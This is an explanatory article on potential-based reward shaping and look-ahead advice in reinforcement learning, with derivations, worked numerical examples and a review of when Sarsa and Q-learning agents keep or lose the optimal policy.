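# Potential-based advice: reward shaping with potentials over states and actions

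## Reward shaping and why one would advise on actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward shaping adds an extra reward to the one that defines the task, so that the agent learns faster. Potential-based advice, which Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced in 2003, is a form of reward shaping for a designer who has an opinion about what the agent should do (turn left here, brake there) rather than about which situations are good to be in. It is attractive because bad advice might slow the agent's learning without harming its final behaviour. Whether this holds depends on how the agent learns and how it picks its actions.

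Reward shaping is used because a task's own reward is often rare. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) ran agents on a 20 by 20 grid where the only reward is one point for reaching the far corner. An agent that starts with all its estimates at zero moves at random until it first reaches that corner, and its estimates don't change before then.

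### The learning problem

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and r₂ the one after it. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return.

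The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows some policy from then on. For the best possible policy, the action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states. An agent that has these optimal values can follow an optimal policy by choosing the action with the highest Q(s,a) in every state, which is called greedy selection. An agent that is greedy from the start may never discover that it underrates an action, so many agents are instead ε-greedy, choosing at random with a small probability ε and greedily otherwise.

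### Sarsa and Q-learning

The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate Q from experience. Temporal-difference learning does this one step at a time. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with the reward that it just received plus the discounted estimate for the situation in which it landed, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The two standard versions differ in one place. Sarsa uses the update

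Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target, and a′ stands for the action that the agent actually takes next. (The name spells out the ingredients: state, action, reward, state, action.) Q-learning uses

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where a′ is the action with the highest current estimate in s′, whether or not the agent goes on to take it.

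Suppose Q(s,a) is 5, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. In the next state the estimates are 4 for left and 10 for right, and the agent, exploring, goes left. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which lowers the estimate to 4.8. Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, which raises it to 7.5. The updates go in opposite directions only because the two rules use a different next action, a′, in the target. With ordinary rewards, the choice of a′ affects only the value estimate. The shaping reward in look-ahead advice, the main form of potential-based advice, also depends on a′, so it can't be defined without specifying which learning rule the agent uses.

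Both rules come with convergence guarantees when the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action. The study notes *temporal difference learning* (2021), on the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, give the conditions. Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Sarsa needs that too, and it also needs the agent's policy to become greedy in the limit, since Sarsa estimates the value of what the agent really does, random exploration included. (Both results also assume that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.)

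### Shaping with a state potential

A shaped agent learns from R + F, where F is the shaping reward, but its designer cares only about R. Q′ denotes the action values under R + F. An F that looks sensible can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus each time it drove towards the goal.

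Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the failure with a row of states whose goal is at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If every step to the right also earns a bonus of 3, a step right nets +2 and a step left nets −1. Each round trip then gains 1, so an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more reward than any agent that heads for the goal. The fix is to replace the bonus with the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each state to the right. A step right still nets +2, but a step left now nets −4, so a round trip totals −2, as it did before shaping.

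Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. Let Φ(s) be any function that rates states (a state potential), and let the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Then every policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R, and the other way round. The reason takes one line. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … the discounted shaping rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on; each positive term cancels against the negative term of the following step, and only −Φ(s₀) survives. Hence

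Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term is the same for every action in the state, so it cannot change their ranking. If left is worth 7 and right 9, and the state has potential 5, the shaped values are 2 and 4, and right is still better by 2. Klassen points out that the identity holds for any policy, not only the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is nearly optimal in the original. This matters in practice because few learners reach the exact optimum.

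For the cancellation to work, the last term on the path must vanish. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the conditions for this. In a task that runs forever, Φ must be bounded and γ below 1, so that discounting shrinks the last term to nothing. In a task that ends, designers usually set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The paper also corrects a common misreading of the theorem, that a loop earns no shaping reward. Individual steps around a loop can earn a fair amount, but the total shaping reward is the same constant for every policy, so no policy gains on another by looping.

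Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from a positive linear rescaling of the reward, potential differences of this kind are the only change to the reward for a transition that is safe in every task. Any other change makes a suboptimal policy look best in some Markov decision process, unless the designer can assume more about the task. This is a problem for anyone who wants to reward particular actions.

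### What a state potential leaves out

The potential in the 1999 theorem rates states, so a designer has to know roughly how good each state is to write a good one. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which amounts to most of the solution. Even an easy example from Klassen's slides requires knowledge of the task. Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a grid where each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, with a reward of −1 per step. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, an estimate of the number of steps remaining. To write it, they needed a map, the position of the goal and the slip rate.

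People who know a task often know rules about which action to take. For a car with a weak engine that has to rock itself out of a valley, "accelerate in the direction you are moving" is a good rule of thumb, and a person can know it without knowing how many seconds the car will need from a given position and speed. Behboudian and colleagues used two more rules of this type. On their grid, where the goal is at the bottom right, the advice was to move right or down. For a cart with a pole balanced on top, it was to push the cart towards the side to which the pole leans. They note that a person may find it difficult or even impossible to express such advice as a potential.

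A designer could try to encode the car rule in a state potential, for example by giving higher speeds a higher potential, but the resulting reward would depend on the state the car ends up in, which the slope affects as much as the engine does. A car that follows the advice while climbing still loses speed and is penalised. The other actions would have slowed it even more, so the advised action is still the best, but the agent learns this only by trying the alternatives.

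Wiewiora (2003) made the limitation exact for learners that keep a table in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. He compared a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards from Φ(s) with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its initial values. Given the same sequence of experiences, both learners update their tables identically. They also choose actions in the same way if the selection rule depends only on differences between action values, as greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection do (softmax makes better-valued actions exponentially more likely). Shaping with a state potential is therefore equivalent to adding the same amount to the initial value of every action in a state. If those values are otherwise equal, the agent has no preference among actions when it first reaches the state, so the potential has not provided the advice it was meant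 to give.

Rewarding the recommended action directly can lead the agent to collect rewards without reaching the goal. Suppose the grid agent received +1 for every move right or down, without using a potential. Ignoring discounting, the shortest route to the goal would earn 39 points, 38 for the moves and one for reaching the goal. An agent that alternated right and left would earn a point every second step, so it could collect 5,000 points in an episode of 10,000 steps, the maximum length on this grid. The bicycle example has the same problem. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan kept the potential but made it depend on both state and action, written Φ(s,a). The designer can then rate actions, while the added reward is still only a difference in potential. Their look-ahead version compares the current step with the next one, and their look-back version compares it with the previous one.

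### Three claims behind the word "invariance"

For a state potential, "policy invariance" has a clear meaning, namely that the optimal policies stay the same. Once the potential depends on the action, the word becomes slippery, because at least three different claims go by that name:

- Plain greedy selection stays optimal. Whoever picks the action with the highest Q′(s,a) in each state behaves optimally in the original task, with no correction of any sort.
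- The optimum is recoverable. Q′ may rank the actions wrongly, but a known correction restores the right ranking.
- The algorithm converges. A particular learning rule, with a particular way of choosing actions, ends up with an optimal policy for the original task.

Behboudian and colleagues use "policy invariant" in all three ways within a single paper. They call the 1999 method policy invariant because it does not alter the optimal policy. They write that an agent with a state-action potential must choose by Q′(s,a) + Φ(s,a) "in order to be policy-invariant", which is a claim about recoverability. Their own method biases the agent's choices and lets the bias fade, and they offer as evidence of its policy invariance that the agent converges to the optimal policy under misleading advice.

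A potential over states alone shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). The ranking of actions therefore stays the same, and adding Φ(s) back does not affect which action is chosen. R + F is also an ordinary reward on a Markov decision process, so the standard convergence results for tabular Q-learning and Sarsa still apply. When the potential also depends on actions, the difference between Q′ and Q can vary between actions in the same state, so greedy selection on Q′ may choose the wrong action even when the optimum can be recovered exactly. In the look-ahead form, the shaping reward also depends on the next action, a′, and the usual convergence proofs do not cover such rewards without further argument.

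A learner can also estimate Q′ perfectly and still act badly if Q′ ranks the wrong action highest and nobody applies the correction. Even when the shaped task has the right optimum, a learner may fail to find it in a reasonable time. For potentials that change during training, Bahrpeyma stresses that the invariance theorem concerns the shaped decision problem, not any particular learning algorithm. The theorem does not establish what happens when a neural network replaces the table or when the agent learns from stored experience.

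Shaping is meant to speed up learning, but a badly chosen state potential can satisfy the 1999 theorem and still leave the agent slower than it would have been without shaping. Wiewiora derives this risk from his equivalence, under which a state potential acts as a set of initial values. In tasks where the agent has to find a goal, initial values below the true ones can make the time to the first success exponential in the number of states and actions, while optimistic initial values keep it polynomial if the environment is deterministic.

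## Look-ahead advice and its correction

Look-ahead advice takes the 1999 formula for shaping and lets the potential rate actions as well as states. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, lands in s′ and goes on to take a′. The shaping reward for the first of these two steps is

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, claimed that potentials over states and actions let a designer build arbitrary advice into the rewards "without altering the optimal policy". For look-ahead advice, this is true only if the agent adds the potential back to its learned values whenever it compares actions. Otherwise it undervalues the actions that the designer recommended.

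### A reward that depends on the next action

In a Markov decision process, the reward for a step depends only on the state, the action and the next state. The shaping reward in look-ahead advice also depends on the action the agent takes next. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the designer gives the action "right" in state s a potential of 4. In the next state, s′, "up" has a potential of 2 and "down" has 0. The same move right from s into s′ then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2 if the agent goes up next, and −4 if it goes down.

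The average shaping reward for taking a in s is therefore γE[Φ(s′,a′)] − Φ(s,a), where the expectation is over the possible next states and the actions the policy might choose there. As the agent learns, its policy changes, and so does this average. So R + F is not a fixed reward function, and the 1999 theorem, which compares the optimal policies of two ordinary decision processes, does not apply to it.

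Ng and colleagues' converse result does not rule out look-ahead advice, because look-ahead advice falls outside the result's assumptions. The result concerns rewards for transitions, and it assumes that the agent keeps choosing actions by their learned values.

The learner can still compute F without extra work, because a′ is the next action that Sarsa or Q-learning already uses in its target.

### Adding up the shaping rewards

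Along any path, the discounted shaping rewards are γΦ(s₁,a₁) − Φ(s₀,a₀), then γ²Φ(s₂,a₂) − γΦ(s₁,a₁), and so on. The intermediate terms cancel, as they do for a state potential, leaving a total of γᴺΦ(s_N,a_N) − Φ(s₀,a₀) after N steps. In an endless task with discounting and a bounded potential, the first of these terms again goes to zero as N grows. Behboudian and colleagues write the infinite sum as a limit before they cancel anything, so that the leftover term stays visible.

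As a check, suppose an episode lasts three steps, the actions taken have potentials 4, 2 and 3, and the terminal state has potential zero. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards are 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2, then 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, then −3. Their discounted sum is −2.2 + 0.63 − 2.43 = −4, which is the negative of the first action's potential.

The cancellation works on every path, so it also works on average. For an agent that takes a in s and then follows any fixed policy,

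Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) state the identity in this form in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*. The subtracted term depends only on the first state and action, so the best way to continue after taking a in s is the same with or without the advice. The identity therefore also holds for the optimal values.

In a task that ends, the usual convention removes the leftover term by giving terminal states, where there is no action to rate, a potential of zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example, using a state potential, of what can go wrong without this convention. An agent can end the episode in two ways, with a reward of either 0 or 100. The worse ending has a potential of 1,000, the better one has a potential of 10, and the state before them has a potential of zero. With γ = 0.9,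 the shaped rewards are 900 for the worse ending and 109 for the better one. The agent learns to prefer the worse ending for any γ above 10/99.

Grześ also points out that when an episode stops at a time limit, the state the agent is in counts as terminal. That state must have a potential of zero in that episode, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The same reasoning applies to look-ahead advice because the leftover term has the same form.

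### Biased greedy selection

Subtracting a different potential from each action's value can change the order of the actions. Suppose that in the earlier state, where left is worth 7 and right is worth 9, the designer correctly recommends right by giving it a potential of 5 and left a potential of 0. An agent that has learned perfectly ends up with Q′ = 7 for left and Q′ = 4 for right.

This happens because the potential of an action enters the rewards twice. Shaping adds γΦ(s′,a′) to the reward on the step before a′ and subtracts Φ(s′,a′) on the step in which the agent takes a′. The learning rule attributes the addition to the previous action and the subtraction to a′, so recommending an action lowers that action's learned value.

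Biased greedy selection refunds that cost. In each state the agent picks the action with the highest

Q′(s,a) + Φ(s,a)

In the example, the sums are 7 + 0 = 7 for left and 4 + 5 = 9 for right, which are the original values. This works for any potential because Q′ + Φ = Q by the identity.

Action selection is "biased" only until the learned values are accurate. At the start of training, when every learned value is zero, the agent ranks actions by the advice Φ alone. Once the values are accurate, adding Φ to them cancels the effect of the advice. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the same condition in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, where they write that policy invariance requires removing the potential from the final Q-values. Since look-ahead advice leaves the learned values too low by Φ, removing the potential means adding Φ.

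A Sarsa agent must apply the correction during training. Sarsa estimates the value of the policy that the agent follows, so if the agent chooses actions by Q′ throughout training, it learns the values of a policy that the advice has distorted. Adding Φ afterwards recovers that policy's values under the original reward, which may not be the optimal values.

Q-learning also needs the correction inside its update. Suppose that in s′ the learned values Q′ are 1 for up and 2 for down, and the potentials Φ are 2 and 0. Up is the better action, because Q′ + Φ is 3 for up and 2 for down. If the update picks a′ by the highest Q′, it picks down, and the shaping reward plus the discounted next value is 0.9 × 2 − Φ(s,a) = 1.8 − Φ(s,a). If it picks a′ by the highest Q′ + Φ, it picks up, and the total is 0.9 × 3 − Φ(s,a) = 2.7 − Φ(s,a). Only the second choice matches ordinary Q-learning on the original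 task.

### The equivalence with initial values

So far the argument has concerned the values that a learner would reach with unlimited experience. In their Theorem 1, Wiewiora and colleagues consider the updates made during learning. They compare two tabular learners that go through the same sequence of experiences. One starts with a table Q₀(s,a) and receives look-ahead advice. The other starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s,a) and receives no advice. The theorem is that every experience changes both tables by the same amount.

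The proof goes by induction. Before the first update, neither table has changed. Now suppose the changes have been equal so far, and write D(s,a) for the total change to an entry. The advised learner's next error, the quantity that it multiplies by the learning rate, is

r + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) + γ[Q₀(s′,a′) + D(s′,a′)] − [Q₀(s,a) + D(s,a)]

and the unadvised learner's is

r + γ[Q₀(s′,a′) + Φ(s′,a′) + D(s′,a′)] − [Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s,a) + D(s,a)]

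These are the same terms in a different order. The advised learner gets the potentials through its reward, while the unadvised learner gets them through its table. Wiewiora uses the same argument in his note on initial values, with state potentials Φ(s) in place of Φ(s,a).

As a corollary, the two learners choose each action with the same probability if the advised learner chooses by its biased values and the unadvised learner by its plain ones. This is because the advised learner's biased values are Q₀ + D + Φ, the same values that the unadvised learner has in its table. For state potentials, Wiewiora had to assume a selection rule that depends only on the differences between values. That assumption is unnecessary here because the values themselves are identical.

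One update illustrates the equivalence. The potentials are the same as before, with 4 for right and 0 for left in s, and 2 for up and 0 for down in s′. Q₀ is zero everywhere, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The agent moves right, receives a task reward of 1, and chooses up as its next action.

| | Advised learner | Unadvised learner starting at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Old value of right | 0 | 4 |
| Shaping reward | 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2 | none |
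| Target | 1 − 2.2 + 0.9 × 0 = −1.2 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |
| Error | −1.2 − 0 = −1.2 | 2.8 − 4 = −1.2 |
| New value of right | −0.6 | 3.4 |
| Value used to choose | −0.6 + 4 = 3.4 | 3.4 |

Both learners still prefer right, at 3.4 against 0 for left. If the advised learner had compared its raw values, −0.6 for right and 0 for left, it would have switched to left after one step.

The equivalence settles the question of convergence for tabular learning. The standard proofs do not allow for a reward that depends on a′, but the unadvised learner is an ordinary one with unusual starting values. As Grześ notes, Q-learning converges to the optimal values from any starting values if the learning rate falls appropriately. This result therefore carries over to an advised Q-learner that applies the correction in both places. Convergence also carries over to Sarsa with biased selection, under Sarsa's usual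 conditions.

The corollary also makes look-ahead advice redundant when the agent stores its values in a table. The designer can initialize the table with Φ(s,a), leave the rewards unchanged, and let the agent choose actions using the table's values alone. Wiewiora recommends this for state potentials in tasks with discrete states, and the corollary extends it to potentials over states and actions.

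Finally, the equivalence gives an idea of how long bad advice lasts. With learning rate α, each update keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old estimate, so at α = 0.02 an entry needs 35 updates before less than half of its starting value remains. This ignores advice that flows back in through the estimates for later states, which would make it last longer. If the designer has wrongly given the best action a low potential, the agent hardly ever tries it. An agent with four actions that explores uniformly at random one time in ten takes a given non-greedy action on one visit in 40, so those 35 updates require about 1,400 visits to the state. Bad advice can therefore greatly delay learning, even though the guarantee about the final policy still holds.

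### What "arbitrary advice" covers

The advice in the 2003 paper is arbitrary in the sense that Φ can be any bounded function of states and actions, so the designer doesn't have to know anything true about the task. But the advice has to be a potential rather than a reward. A designer who wants to give the agent one point for every move to the right has to choose values for Φ instead, and by the equivalence, those values serve as an initial guess at the long-run value of each action.

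The potential has to be on the same scale as the action values. If the best action in a state is worth 2 more than the others, a potential that favours a wrong action by 3 is a modest error, while one that favours it by 100 takes much more experience to overcome. The ideal potential is the optimal action value, because Q′ is then zero everywhere and the agent has nothing left to learn.

With look-ahead advice, the optimal policy can be recovered by correcting greedy action selection, which may not be optimal without the correction. The designer can always apply this correction because they defined Φ. Convergence also follows for tabular learners.

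### The 2003 gridworld

Wiewiora and colleagues tested their advice on a 10-by-10 grid modelled on the one Ng and colleagues used. In both, moves succeed with probability 0.8 and each step gives a reward of −1. The agent must cross from one corner to the opposite corner, and there is no discounting. It learned by Sarsa with a learning rate of 0.02 and took the greedy action with probability 0.9.

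They compared three potentials. One estimated the value of each state, another estimated the advantage of each action (how much better or worse it is than the best action in the same state), and the third combined them. The comparison separates two things a designer might know, namely how far the agent is from the goal and which way it should go.

Ng and colleagues assume about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they estimate the value of a square at distance d as −d/0.8. The start, 18 moves from the goal, has a value of about −22.5. The average distance over the 99 squares other than the goal is 9.1, which gives an average value of −11.4, close to the 2003 paper's figure of about −12. A move away from the goal loses 0.8 squares where a good move would gain 0.8. Making up the difference of 1.6 squares takes two steps, so the advantage of the bad move is about −2, at least for squares that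 aren't next to a wall.

The potential for advantages alone produced the odd result. With look-ahead advice, the agent began with the optimal policy and later abandoned it.

The corollary explains why. The agent behaved like an unadvised learner whose table starts at about 0 for every move towards the goal and about −2 for every move away from it. These values rank the moves correctly, so the agent at first heads straight for the goal, but they are too high, since the true values average −12. Each time the agent makes a good move, it receives a reward of −1, lands on a square whose best action also has an estimate near 0, and lowers its estimate of that move. While the estimates on neighbouring squares fall together, each update lowers an entry by about 0.02, so a good move's estimate reaches −2 after roughly 100 updates. The agent has rarely tried the moves away from the goal, so their estimates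 are still near −2 and they now look just as good. The agent starts trying them and takes a long time to learn that they are worse.

Optimistic initial values encourage exploration, which helps an agent that still has to find the goal. This agent could already reach the goal, so exploring only led it away from its route.

The potential for state values, by contrast, sets the level about right on every square but, like any state potential, leaves the agent to discover the direction. The shaping reward helps it do so quickly, since a successful step towards the goal earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 and a step away earns −1 − 1.25 = −2.25. The combined potential starts the table near the true action values, with both the order and the level about right, so by the equivalence the agent has little to unlearn.

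In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the initial values matter even when the potential is perfect. They trained Q-learning agents on a 25 by 25 grid, using the optimal state values as the potential. Agents whose values all started at 1 or at −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Agents that started at zero converged quickly, though their performance took longer to settle. When all values start equal, the first update to an entry raises it only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial value. On the 2003 grid γ is 1, so the threshold is zero. An agent that follows advantage-only advice gets a shaped reward of about −1 on each step, because the potentials of successive recommended actions cancel, so every early update lowers the value of a recommended action.

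Müller and Kudenko propose shifting the potential by a constant in every non-terminal state, which preserves the ranking of the potentials in those states. Similarly, lowering all the advantage potentials by 12 would help here by starting the table at the right average, although its initial values would be too low near the goal and too high near the start. Müller and Kudenko warn that the shift also changes the shaping reward for ending an episode, which can lead an agent to seek bad endings or avoid good ones. This risk is small on a grid where episodes end only at the goal.

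### Beyond tables

Theorem 1 assumes that the learner keeps a separate entry for every state and action. In most large tasks, the learner has to share estimates between similar states. The potential then causes problems if it distinguishes states that the learner cannot tell apart.

Suppose two states share one stored value per action, and every action ends the episode. In both states right is worth 5 and left is worth 4. The designer gives right a potential of 0 in the first state and 6 in the second, and gives left 0 in both. The learner now receives 5 for going right in the first state and 5 − 6 = −1 in the second. Because both rewards update the same stored value, the potential acts like noise. If the learner visits the two states equally often, its estimate for right hovers around the average, 2. Biased selection in the first state then compares 2 + 0 for right with 4 + 0 for left and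 wrongly picks left. Without advice, the learner would have found the values 5 and 4 and chosen correctly in both states.

Xiao and colleagues raise a related problem for learners that use a function approximator such as a neural network. These learners are trained by gradient descent, which is sensitive to the initial parameters, so shaping may no longer have the same effect as changing the initial values. Their remark concerns state potentials and a variant of Q-learning that also rewards randomness in the policy, but the same reasoning applies to potentials over actions.

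A narrower equivalence still holds. An advised network with biased selection makes the same updates as an unadvised learner whose value estimate is the network's output plus the fixed function Φ. The errors are equal, by the same rearrangement as before, and the gradients are equal because Φ has no adjustable parameters. The network therefore has to learn Q − Φ. If Φ changes abruptly where Q is smooth, this difference is harder to fit than Q, and any error in the fit directly affects the agent's choice of action.

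## What happens when the correction is left out

Under look-ahead advice, plain greedy selection ranks actions by Q − Φ, which penalizes the actions the advice favors. For example, a state might have two actions that both end the episode, one worth 1 and the other worth 0.8. A designer who knows which is better might give the first action a potential of 0.5 and the second a potential of zero. The shaped values are then 0.5 and 0.8, so the agent picks the worse action, which it would not have done without the advice.

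If the designer had given bad advice by putting the 0.5 on the worse action, the shaped values would be 1 and 0.3, and the agent would choose the better action by a wider margin than with no advice.

If the designer flips the sign and gives recommended actions a negative potential, plain greedy selection favours them permanently, even when they are worse. For example, a potential of −0.5 on the worse action gives it a shaped value of 1.3, against 1 for the better one, and no amount of experience corrects this. Biased greedy selection avoids this problem as well as the one with positive potentials.

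### How much potential is safe

Whether the agent goes wrong depends on the size of the potential compared with what is at stake in the choice. The action gap is the difference in original value between the best action in a state and another action, which is 0.2 in the example. Let a* be the best action in state s, and let Q be the optimal values. An agent that evaluates the optimal policy under look-ahead advice finds the value Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a) for each action. It goes on choosing a* over another action a if

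Q(s,a*) − Φ(s,a*) > Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

which rearranges to

Φ(s,a*) − Φ(s,a) < Q(s,a*) − Q(s,a)

A policy is stable if it is greedy with respect to its own shaped values, so an agent that evaluates it exactly has no reason to change it. The optimal policy is stable if, in every state, the best action's potential exceeds any other action's by less than the action gap. If the difference is larger than the gap for even one action in one state, the agent stops choosing the best action there.

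Forbes and colleagues give a more general condition that covers any shaping reward. After the expected shaping return is added, every action that was suboptimal under the original reward must still be worse than the best one, and all optimal policies must remain equally good. For look-ahead advice the expected shaping return is −Φ(s,a), so their condition becomes the inequality above plus a requirement that equally good actions have equal potentials. That requirement matters only if every optimal policy must be preserved, since an agent that needs just one can break the tie either way.

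A potential that depends only on the state always satisfies the inequality, because it makes the left-hand side zero. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this kind of advice uniform, and calls advice nonuniform when its potential differs between actions.

Accurate advice about actions cancels the differences that plain greedy selection relies on. If the potential equals the optimal action values, the shaped values are all zero, so plain greedy selection picks at random. If the designer overstates all the values by 10%, Q − Φ is −0.1 times Q, and plain greedy selection picks the worst action in every state. The advantage potential on the 2003 gridworld roughly matched the true differences between moves, so the shaped values of good and bad moves would also come out about equal.

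Action gaps can also be very small in tasks with discounting. On the 20 by 20 grid with a single reward of 1 at the goal, a move away from the goal adds two steps to the path, so it is worth γ² times as much as a good move. The 2015 study that introduced this grid used γ = 0.99. On a square 20 moves from the goal, a good move is worth 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.826 and a move away is worth about 0.810, a gap of 0.016. The gap for such moves stays below 0.02 even next to the goal.

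Suppose a designer turned the advice "move right or down" into a potential of 1 for those moves and 0 for the others. That potential is at least 50 times too large for plain greedy selection, and it makes the policy of always moving up or left stable. An agent that follows this policy never receives any reward, so the unadvised moves have a shaped value of 0. The advised moves have a shaped value of −1, except for the final move into the goal, where the reward of 1 cancels the potential and produces a tie. The agent could therefore settle in the corner opposite the goal, even though the advice was correct on every square.

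A designer could shrink the potential until it passes the test, but this would be of little use, because under plain greedy selection even a safe potential only narrows the lead of the action it recommends.

### Bonus on one step, charge on the next

The shaping rewards can change the agent's behaviour even though they cancel over the whole return, because they cancel across two steps and the agent chooses its action between those steps.

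We can extend the first example by adding a state s before its two-action state, s′. In s the agent has a single action, which gives no reward, has zero potential and leads to s′. With γ = 0.9, an agent that is going to take the better action in s′ receives a bonus of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on the way there. It then collects 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is worth 0.45 when discounted to s, for a total of 0.9. An agent that is going to take the worse action gets no bonus and later collects 0.8, which is worth 0.72 when discounted to s. Both totals are the same as they would be without advice, and the better action has the higher total.

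Once the agent is in s′, it compares 0.5 with 0.8, because the learning rule has already credited the bonus to the action in s and only the charge remains. The better action in s′ therefore looks worse when evaluated from s′, even though it looks better when evaluated from s.

In an ordinary decision process, the best way to continue from s′ is the same whether judged from s′ or from an earlier state, and the Bellman optimality equation relies on this. Look-ahead advice breaks this property because the reward for the step into s′ depends on the action the agent takes in s′.

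The problem can also be hard to see early in training. When all values start at zero, the first update for the action in s includes the bonus but not the charge, because the estimate for the next action is still zero. For a while, this makes actions look better if they lead to states where the agent follows the advice. The advantage disappears as the estimates in s′ come to include the charge, but the penalty on the recommended action remains. A faster start in a short experiment is therefore poor evidence that the correction was unnecessary.

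### A task in which no policy is stable

An ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy, and that policy is stable. Under look-ahead advice with plain greedy selection, there may be no stable deterministic policy, even with only two states.

In state 1 the agent can exit for a reward of 0.5 or move to state 2. In state 2 it can exit for a reward of 1 or move to state 1. Exiting ends the episode, moves give no reward, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to move in state 1 and exit in state 2. Its discounted return is 0.9 from state 1 and 1 from state 2. A designer who knows this gives exiting in state 2 a potential of 0.3 and every other state-action pair a potential of zero.

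Policy iteration is a standard method that evaluates the current policy exactly, switches to the greedy action in every state, and repeats. The table shows the results of applying it to all four deterministic policies, using the shaped values Q − Φ.

| Current policy (state 1, state 2) | Exit in 1 | Move in 1 | Exit in 2 | Move in 2 | Greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exit, exit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.45 | move, exit |
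| move, exit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.81 | move, move |
| move, move | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | exit, exit |
| exit, move | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.7 | 0.45 | exit, exit |

The second row is the optimal policy. Exiting in state 2 gives a reward of 1, which the potential lowers to 0.7. Moving to state 1, coming back and then exiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, so the agent switches to the round trip. But the round trip is worth 0.81 only if the agent exits when it returns. Now that it moves in both states, it never exits, so moving is worth nothing. It then switches to exiting in both states, finds that moving from state 1 to state 2 is worth 0.9, and returns to the optimal policy, which it abandons again. The fourth policy leads into the same cycle.

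With biased greedy selection, the agent adds the potential of 0.3 back to the shaped value of exiting in state 2, compares 1 with 0.81, and keeps the optimal policy. Plain greedy selection also keeps the optimal policy if the potential is only 0.1, which is smaller than the action gap of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The shaped value of exiting is then 0.9, which is still higher than 0.81.

Stronger advice, with a potential above 0.55, can make the agent settle on the bad policy of exiting in state 1 and moving in state 2. With a potential of 0.6, exiting in state 2 has a shaped value of 0.4, while moving to state 1 and exiting there is worth 0.45. An agent that starts in state 2 therefore gives up a reward of 1, which the designer advised it to take, for a later reward of 0.5. Adding the potential back after training corrects the choice in state 2 but not in state 1. The agent still exits in state 1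 for 0.5, because moving from there was worth only 0.405 under the policy it followed during training. This is why a Sarsa agent must apply the correction during training.

A learner that updates gradually, instead of switching policies all at once, also has trouble. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning requires that small changes in the estimates cause only small changes in the targets. Here the target for moving out of state 1 depends on which action has the higher estimate in state 2. Suppose both estimates in state 2 are close to 0.7. If the estimate for exiting is slightly higher, the target is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.9. If the estimate for moving is slightly higher, there is no bonus and the target is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A tiny change in the estimates can move the target by 0.27.

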